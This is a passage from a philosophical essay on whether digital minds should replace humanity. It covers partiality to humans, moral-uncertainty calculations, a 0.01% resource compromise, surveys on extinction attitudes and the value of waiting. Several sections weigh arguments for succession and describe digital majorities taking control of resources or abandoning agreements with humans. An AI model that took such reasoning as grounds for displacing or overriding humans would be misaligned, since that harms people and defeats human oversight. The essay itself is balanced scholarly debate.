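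Williams has another objection to impartiality. Utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would also take on everyone's happiness. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation, and recalls Dostoevsky's question of whether anyone would build a happy world on the torture of one child. If Grau is right, a blissful digital civilisation with a few tormented minds would be no improvement. But a human future would also contain tormented people, so his reply gives little reason to prefer it.

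Singer answers the question "Which side are you on?" by saying he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing humanity, but he thinks we should agree to it if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Agreeing is easier when the aim is to prevent misery than when it is to add bliss, which is the promised benefit of succession. Savulescu suggests that people could resist out of self-interest even if morality required them to give in. Grau objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be morally justified.

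Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people once widely accepted similar arguments for favouring their own group, and used them to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Anyone who proposes a special privilege for humans should therefore ask whether it resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy. Shulman and Bostrom accept that treating digital minds differently need not be unjust, since some digital minds may differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. But this does not excuse treating a mind worse when it closely resembles ours or has greater needs.

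Defenders of partiality usually reply by comparing it to family loyalty. Parents who feed their own children first do not deny that other children have equal status. Partiality to humanity is likewise compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. These defenders say racism differs from family loyalty because family relationships are valuable and a shared skin colour is not.

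The reply works only if being fellow humans is also a valuable relationship. John Cottingham suggests that partiality is justifiable when it has a place in most plausible plans for human flourishing, and that partiality to one's race fails this test. Pugh and colleagues object that the test would permit racism in a society where racism helped people flourish. A stricter test would require the relationship to be valuable for its own sake, but Pugh and colleagues report that Cottingham and Scheffler both doubt that partiality to humanity can be justified this way.

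A preference based on closeness may not favour humans at all. Digital minds might work as our administrators, advisers and personal assistants, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that we could have closer social ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world. On that basis, someone whose digital assistant had helped her every day for thirty years would have more reason to save it than to save a stranger in another country. She would still share an evolutionary history with the stranger, but few people feel that this matters as much as thirty years together.

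Families also accept limits on their loyalty. A judge may not favour her brother in court, and a parent may not take another child's dinner to feed her own. A government that rations electricity between human and digital citizens seems to have a role more like a judge's than a parent's, although states generally give more help to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners.

Williams observes that many people object to group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans' loyalty to their own kind looks like that of a dominant group as long as humans control every digital mind. It would look more like that of a minority trying to survive if digital minds came to outnumber humans and control most resources.

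### How strong must partiality be?

Suppose each unit of human welfare counts *p* times as much as a unit of digital welfare. A human at 10 outweighs *n* digital minds at 1,000 each only if

p × 10 > n × 1,000

so *p* must be more than 100 to resist one digital mind, and more than 1,000 to resist ten. If engineers later built minds with a welfare of a million, resisting ten of them would take a *p* of more than a million. Numbers alone have the same effect. On the estimate that Torres cites, the universe could hold more than 10⁴⁸ digital people for every human alive, so *p* would have to exceed 10⁴⁸ even if their lives were no better than ours.

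Ordinary loyalty is much weaker than this. Saving a brother before two strangers requires giving his life a little over twice the weight of a stranger's, and many people would hesitate to let a hundred strangers drown for him. The tie between all humans is presumably weaker than the tie between brothers. McMahan thinks that even if membership of the species were valuable in the right way, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for its members.

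A very large weight would also apply to pain. If *p* were 1,000, sparing a human 1 unit of pain would take priority over sparing an existing digital mind 999 units.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the question into an explicit parameter. At each moment, their measure of social welfare is

U(human consumption) + λ × V(resources used by unverified AI)

where unverified AI is AI whose work people have not checked and which has drifted away from what they intended. The "identity parameter" λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, AI is a parasite and the resources it uses are a pure loss. At 1, it is humanity's successor, and even the collapse of human consumption is acceptable if the AI civilisation gains enough.

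Their V does not measure conscious welfare. If it did, human welfare would count 1/λ times as much as digital welfare. In the standard example, λ would then have to be below 0.01 to rule out replacement by one digital mind, and below 0.001 to rule out replacement by ten. Only a λ of 0 would rule out replacement by any number of digital minds, and digital suffering would then count for nothing.

Because the gap in welfare between digital minds and humans can always grow, giving human interests a finite extra weight can't always rule out replacement. Giving them absolute priority would be enough, but, like the human-first ranking that Cato and Ishida consider, it would put preventing one human headache before preventing any amount of digital agony.

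A better model is the way parents refuse to exchange their child for a happier one. A possible replacement's happiness, however great, gives them no reason to give up their child, so they don't weigh it against their child's welfare, even with extra weight on their child's side. If people may love humanity in a similar way, they can refuse to replace it however much happier digital minds would be. They can also admit that the digital world would be better from an impartial point of view, because they claim only that they are permitted not to bring it about.

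This kind of partiality permits people to keep humanity going but does not oblige them to, so those who would prefer digital heirs do nothing wrong by having them instead of children. It also applies only to possible replacements. People must still consider the interests of digital minds that already exist, just as parents who would never exchange their daughter can't dismiss a starving child next door as irrelevant.

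Where digital minds already exist, humans who favour their own kind could claim a limited share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare their 0.01% share for humans with the protection that societies give to minorities with high support costs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. This share would never deprive digital minds of more than 0.01% of what they could have, however efficient they became. Together with a constraint against killing, it could keep humanity in existence without making digital interests count for almost nothing.

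### Who counts as "us"?

People who upload their minds or alter themselves radically might still count as human, depending on where the reason for partiality comes from. A neighbour who uploaded her mind and kept her memories, sense of humour and friendships might well still be one of us on the everyday idea of humanity that Grau describes, but not on a genetic definition. Her husband's attachment to her could survive the change, provided he believed the upload was really her.

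Cohen's view makes uploading more worrying, because if the process destroys the original person and produces a copy, it is like demolishing the Great Pyramid to build a replica. Smaller changes are easier to defend. Pugh and colleagues point out that someone who wants to improve human nature need not hate it or want to replace it. They add that extending life can preserve what we value in people, since ageing destroys much of it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that more radical changes to our minds could destroy personal identity or other things we value about ourselves.

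Some opponents of succession would accept gradual change if each generation descended from the last and endorsed the next. They compare this to the evolution of humans from apes. On this view, it would be wrong for a separate line of machines to displace humanity, but perhaps not for our descendants to become machines over many centuries. Two futures could therefore end with the same population even though humanity had been replaced in only one of them.

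The condition that changes be endorsed is weaker than it looks, because people's values also change. Someone may fully endorse at forty what would have horrified her at twenty-five. Similarly, every generation in a long series could approve of the next even though the first would have been appalled by the last. A company that designed the generations could also design each one to approve of the next.

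### The recent argument over loyalty and preference

In 2026, Teslo found that only a few people in San Francisco openly welcomed human extinction. She cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which describes humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer's main system. Elon Musk, who once opposed Larry Page's wish for digital successors, now uses the same word. Teslo addresses people who want to preserve humanity, whether out of an ancient attachment to their own kind or because they have children, and has little to say to those who want it to end.

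Other writers on AI have tried to turn such feelings into an argument. They agree that it would be arbitrary to define value so that only biological humans could have it. They object to replacing humanity because they prefer their own kind, just as they would not let anyone sterilise or kill their relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. They expect most humans to share this preference for humanity, though they do not expect strangers to favour the same family. They think the preference needs no justification because people's basic goals never have one.

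One critic answered that he also has an inborn desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. An inborn preference should guide us only if we endorse it on reflection. Defenders replied that loyalty to humanity, unlike the desire to hurt people, does not interfere with our other aims. But it does for anyone who also wants as much joy and diversity as possible. The argument from preference is more persuasive as a claim about whose wishes should count. If most living people want humanity to continue, a small group of engineers has no right to decide otherwise, even if they sincerely prefer machines.

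A parable about a forest makes a point similar to Cohen's. Someone offers to replace a real forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied. Whenever the forest's admirer mentions a quality, they promise more of it. The admirer can reasonably suspect that no list of qualities captures what is good about the forest. Critics complained that plastic made the example too easy, and that a fair comparison would be with a forest of giant living trees, full of wildlife and free of mosquitoes, which many people would gladly accept in place of a heavily logged wood. This reply shows that replacement can be an improvement, but loggers had already damaged the wood, and its trees, unlike humans, had no wish to remain.

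Some critics do not share this attachment. One felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation, and expected neither to resemble him in the ways that mattered. Someone who argues from attachment can reply only that his indifference gives him no right to decide for everyone else. Another critic suggested that people might come to love a compassionate and witty AI more than any child they could have, in which case attachment would support succession instead of counting against it.

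### If digital minds are loyal too

These arguments allow loyalty among digital minds too. On Agar's species-relativism, digital minds could rightly see no value in human life, and on Williams's view they could rally to the defence of their own kind. Some opponents of succession say that people may defend their place in the universe without an objective justification. They have met the objection that AI systems could claim the whole universe on the same grounds, and that the owners of AI companies could use those grounds to ignore everyone else's objections.

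If each side could appeal only to loyalty, the stronger side would win. Humanity is stronger now but might not be for long. Shulman and Bostrom note that equal votes would give a large digital majority control of taxes and property. Humans therefore have a practical interest in the limits that decent families observe, who look after their own first but don't take what others need to live. If digital minds observed the same limits, humans would survive. Those limits would also stop humans from letting digital minds suffer for trivial benefits.

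Humans and digital minds might also live apart. Williams thought that humans and aliens too different to share a society could agree not to attack each other and coexist at a distance. In a recent online debate, someone proposed giving everything within a billion light years to people with ordinary human values and the rest to those who want to fill the universe with the best possible minds. Such a division is difficult because people care about what happens outside their own territory. Someone who objects to digital suffering will still object if it happens in a distant galaxy, and giving her more territory would not compensate for it.

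## What should be done while it is uncertain which view is right?

Philosophers have disagreed about population ethics for decades, and people may have to make decisions about digital minds before the disagreement ends. If nearly everyone shared one of the views that oppose replacing humanity, that would be some reason to rely on it, but the results of surveys and experiments are more mixed.

### What people think about creating happy people

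Narveson's slogan that we are neutral about making happy people is supposed to express common sense. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments, with 5,776 participants, that tested this and related ideas. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. They rated the effect of adding one person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. On average, then, participants thought creating the happy person was about as good as creating the unhappy one was bad.

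A second experiment, with 369 participants, had similar results. Adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, and adding one to a world of 10 billion scored 4.74. In a third experiment, participants preferred a civilisation of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to 10 billion, even though the researchers told them that overpopulation would not be a problem.

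Participants also cared about average happiness. They preferred 1,000 people at the highest level of happiness to a billion people halfway up the scale. This weakens arguments for succession that rely on huge numbers of mildly happy minds. But in the standard example, the digital minds have both higher total and higher average happiness than the human, so neither preference favours the human.

As Caviola and colleagues acknowledge, these results are about which outcomes people think are better, and people may think it good to create someone happy without thinking that anyone has to. They also cite an earlier study by the economist Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the child's happiness and suffering would both be relevant to the decision, and only 15% thought suffering alone would be.

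Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality. He expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. This is a serious worry here because adding the option of a shared world can reverse what several person-affecting views imply.

### What people think about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people agree with Parfit's claim that the loss of the last survivors would matter far more than the deaths of most people. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Choosing the last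 two implies that extinction is uniquely bad.

Other groups saw altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. Another included a reminder of the long-term consequences, and in a third, humanity would have a long and wonderful future if it survived.

| Version of the question | UK sample: extinction uniquely bad | US sample: extinction uniquely bad |
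|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Sterility in place of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Most people therefore agree with Parfit only when they picture a very good future. In the last version, however, participants were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture and that no humans would ever live again, so we cannot tell from their answers which of these losses mattered to them. No version offered happy digital minds as an alternative either, so the result does not clearly favour digital successors, even though they could have a very good future of their own.

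Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that 66% to 70% of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. Between 7% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. One of the most strongly endorsed reasons for calling it bad was the loss of all human progress, a loss that digital successors might prevent. Another was the duty to protect future generations, though it is unclear whether participants would have counted digital minds among them.

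*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The others would not necessarily accept extinction. Participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues mostly thought extinction was bad, but ranked preventing it below improving healthcare and reducing poverty.

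Opinion is more divided among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports on a survey in which about 1,850 people answered the main questions. About 22% agreed and 47% disagreed that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. Among those who considered AI risks a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. Someone could agree and still want humans to survive, so agreement does not show support for succession.

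Such surveys can correct philosophers who mistake their own intuitions for common sense. They are weaker evidence about which view is true, because people's answers are often inconsistent. When Caviola and colleagues described 1,000 people in extreme misery, participants tended to think it would be better if another 1,000 people existed who were slightly less miserable, since this would raise average welfare. When asked directly, they said creating such people was bad. Participants' answers also moved towards the total view when they were told to think carefully.

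Opinions about digital minds may change, too, once people have lived with them. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that ten years after the first digital mind is created, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist, partly because people would become emotionally attached to AI systems.

### Weighing theories by how likely they are

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right could treat the problem like any other choice under uncertainty. Credence is the probability that a person assigns to a view, and choiceworthiness is how strongly the view favours an option. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, multiply its choiceworthiness on each view by the credence in that view and add up the results:

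expected choiceworthiness = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

In the standard example, the ten-for-one swap is a gain of 9,990 on the total view. On a narrow person-affecting view, it is a loss of 10 if the human already exists. With credence *p* in the total view and the rest in the person-affecting view, replacement has positive expected choiceworthiness if

p × 9,990 − (1 − p) × 10 > 0

which is true whenever *p* is above 0.1%. Someone who is 99% sure that the person-affecting view is right should still favour replacement, by this method.

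Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that as the number of lives at stake grows, the method increasingly recommends what the total view or a critical-level view recommends, even to someone who thinks those views unlikely. This is because the stakes rise with every additional life on those views, but not on many rival views. If a trillion digital minds could replace each human, a credence of one in 100 trillion in the total view would be enough for the method to recommend replacement.

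The risk of creating miserable minds can reverse the result. Suppose that the ten digital minds have a 90% chance of welfare 1,000 each and a 10% chance of −1,000 each. Someone has a credence of 10% in the total view and 90% in an asymmetric view, which counts only the misery of new minds. The expected choiceworthiness of replacement is then −110:

- On the total view, the expected gain is 7,990.
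- On the asymmetric view, the expected loss is 1,010.
- Weighted by credence, these are a gain of 799 and a loss of 909.

The method therefore favours the views on which the most is at stake, and those views do not always support succession. But it makes the total view very hard to dismiss, since few people who know the arguments could be 99.9% sure that the view is false.

### Can one compare the stakes?

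This calculation assumes that a unit on one theory is worth the same as a unit on another. But a theory's numbers only show how options compare within that theory, so multiplying them all by 1,000 would not change which option is best on it. Doing this to the person-affecting view would raise the loss from 10 to 10,000, and replacement would then require a credence in the total view of just over 50%. The result is arbitrary unless there is a reason to prefer one scale.

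These two theories have a natural common scale because they have the same implications for people who will exist whatever we choose. On both, it matters if a living human loses 10 units, so we can set the importance of that loss equal on each. The 0.1% threshold still holds on that scale.

Other theories have less in common. Bader's ranking treats populations of different sizes as incomparable, so it provides no number for a ten-for-one swap. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to kill someone for the sake of happy newcomers may deny that the wrong is equivalent to any amount of lost welfare. If the constraint against killing is given a finite weight, enough digital happiness can override it, but if the weight is infinite, even the slightest credence in deontology decides the question.

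The same difficulty arises within consequentialism. On one possible theory, the loss of one human is as bad as the loss of 10 million units of welfare. A person with a credence of only 0.1% in this theory, and 99.9% in the total view, should reject replacement, because the expected loss of 10,000 is slightly greater than the expected gain of 9,980. An advocate of succession can respond with a theory that multiplies the value of digital bliss, and both sides can keep proposing more extreme theories without end. It seems absurd that what people should do would depend on the most extreme theory anyone can think of.

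A rule to ignore any theory with a credence below, say, 1% would depend on how theories are divided. A theory can usually be split into many versions, each with its own critical level or way of identifying people, and every version might fall below the limit. The rule would also not solve the original problem for anyone who gives the total view a 10% chance of being right.

Most people do not seem to set priorities by multiplying probabilities and stakes. Coleman and colleagues asked participants how probable human extinction would have to be for its prevention to become the top priority. The median answer fell from 20% to 9.5% when a question about the death of everyone in a city of a million came first. But that earlier question did not lead participants to give extinction prevention more priority when they compared it with other social issues, and neither did a short course on expected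 value. They may have been reasoning badly, or they may have been right to resist a method that lets enormous stakes outweigh everything else.

### A bargain between theories

Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, conceding what matters little under their own theory in return for what matters most under it. This works well when the theories prioritise different things, as they do in Shulman and Bostrom's three ways of allocating resources. In the table, the best allocation under each theory scores 100 and the worst scores 0. On the total view, a world with humans alone scores close to 0 because it would contain so little of the possible welfare.

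| Allocation | Total view | Ordinary human view | Average with 10% credence in the total view | Average with 50% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 0 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| All to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99 | At least 90 | 91 | 95 |

With these scores, the compromise has the highest average for any credence in the total view between about 9% and 99.99%. Shulman and Bostrom recommend making the compromise more likely and both extremes less likely, whether to hedge against moral error, to respect people who disagree, or to avoid conflict.

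Bargaining doesn't require comparing one theory's scores with another's. Suppose that if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery gives one theory complete control, and each theory's chance of winning equals its credence. If the credences are 50% each, both sets of delegates can expect a score of 50 from the lottery, so both should prefer the compromise. If the credence in the total view is only 5%, the delegates for humanity can expect 95 and should hold out for more than 0.01%. The delegates for the total view can easily concede this, because giving humans 1% would still leave them with a score of 99.

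The outcome depends on what happens without an agreement. If nobody would build digital minds without one, the delegates for humanity have a much stronger position. The human score of 90 also depends on how large the economy becomes, because a 0.01% share that seems generous in a civilisation spread across the solar system would be a disaster in one confined to the Earth. 0.01% of the Sun's output is about two billion times as much energy as humanity uses today, but 0.01% of the Earth's land, divided equally among eight billion people, would give each of them less than two square metres.

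Scoring every theory from 0 to 100 has its own drawback, since it leaves out the possibility that far more is at stake if one theory is true than if another is. Shulman and Bostrom note that similar methods for giving every agent an equal say might count a thermostat as much as a complex mind.

Delegates for theories that give priority to preventing suffering would bargain for safeguards against it instead. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a policy acceptable to all sides should include measures to prevent the efficient production of misery, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off. A total utilitarian has reason to accept them too, since humans and digital minds can both flourish without anyone living an extremely bad life.

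### Would the compromise last?

The compromise is attractive before digital minds exist, but later generations might abandon it if they judge it by expected choiceworthiness on a common scale. Suppose that humans would have a welfare of 1 if they had all resources, and super-beneficiaries would have a welfare of a million. The 0.01% of resources left to humans is worth 0.9 units of welfare to them, but would be worth 100 to super-beneficiaries. Taking it from the humans has positive expected choiceworthiness for anyone whose credence in the total view is above 0.9%. The compromise is therefore stable only if people treat it as a binding agreement and do not redo this calculation whenever they could take the 0.01%.

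Digital minds could reasonably object that they never agreed to the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such arrangements by asking whether we would accept them for humans in similar circumstances. They also extend their principle of equal moral status to beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so humans can't claim a larger share merely because they built the digital minds.

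Whether a 0.01% share is a privilege for humans depends on how many digital minds there are per human. If there were 9,999, it would be an equal share per head. With fewer, humans would have less than an equal share. With more, they would have more than an equal share, and their advantage would grow with the number of digital minds. Even then, digital minds would lose very little by keeping the agreement. The fairness objection would be much stronger if digital minds were dying for lack of resources while humans lived in luxury.

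Rules on reproduction could prevent that. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring creators to get permits, or to post a bond that would cover the needs of the minds they create. Their example of babies made from garden waste suggests that such rules would pass the test. The rules would also make the agreement more stable, since digital minds with plenty of resources would have less reason to break it.

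The consent of digital minds is harder to secure fairly. Their approval of the arrangement is weak evidence that it is just if humans designed them to approve of it, but a digital majority left free to reject it may do so. Humans could partly address this by giving digital minds good reasons to keep the arrangement, such as their own interest in the rules that protect humans. For example, a digital mind that will one day be obsolete might want the law to protect beings who use resources inefficiently.

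### What irreversibility adds

People who keep humanity going can still make way for digital minds later if they conclude that they should, but letting humanity end may be irreversible. This gives people a reason to wait even if they think replacement is probably right.

The value of waiting depends on how much people can learn in the meantime and how much they lose by the delay. Suppose someone has a credence of 50% in the total view and 50% in the person-affecting view, and a century of research would reveal which is true. In the standard example, replacing the human now has an expected choiceworthiness of 4,990. Waiting, and then replacing the human only if the total view is right, has an expected choiceworthiness of 4,995 minus the expected loss from the delay. So waiting is better only if the delay would lose less than 0.1% of the digital minds' welfare.

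Even this narrow margin can justify waiting if the future is long enough. A delay of 100 years removes 0.01% of a digital civilisation that would otherwise last a million years, so waiting is easily the better choice. It removes 1% of one that would otherwise last only 10,000 years, in which case supporters of the total view should not wait for moral philosophy alone.

People who care only about total welfare have a better reason to be patient, because the digital minds might turn out to be unconscious or miserable. If the future would last a million years, a delay of up to 10,000 years would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a happy digital civilisation by one percentage point. These people should therefore be among the last to rush. Delaying replacement also need not delay medical advances for people alive now, unless those advances depend on creating vast numbers of conscious minds.

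Critics of pausing AI development reply that humans might not use the extra time well. They might entrench their own prejudices, and in a century they may be no closer to agreement about population ethics. Digital successors could also continue the inquiry, perhaps faster and better than we could. They might even recreate humans from stored DNA if they decided that humanity's end had been a mistake. But they would have to want to correct the mistake, and they could not bring back the people who had died or a culture that had lost its last members.

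Irreversibility is also a reason for caution about steps well short of extinction. Creating a large population of digital minds would be hard to undo, because deleting them could be as wrong as killing humans. A ban on digital minds would also be irreversible if it came with controls that no later generation could remove, and on the total view it might be the worst mistake. Temporary limits on the number of digital minds would leave more options open than either.

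The small human communities that Shiller would permit for the sake of diversity could place little burden on anyone else. If they were large enough to sustain themselves, their descendants could later repopulate the Earth, provided that opinion changed and digital minds were willing to give back the land. But this protects only the option of having humans in the future. For the billions of people alive when the decision is made, losing their homes or their lives would be irreversible even if a few thousand others survived.
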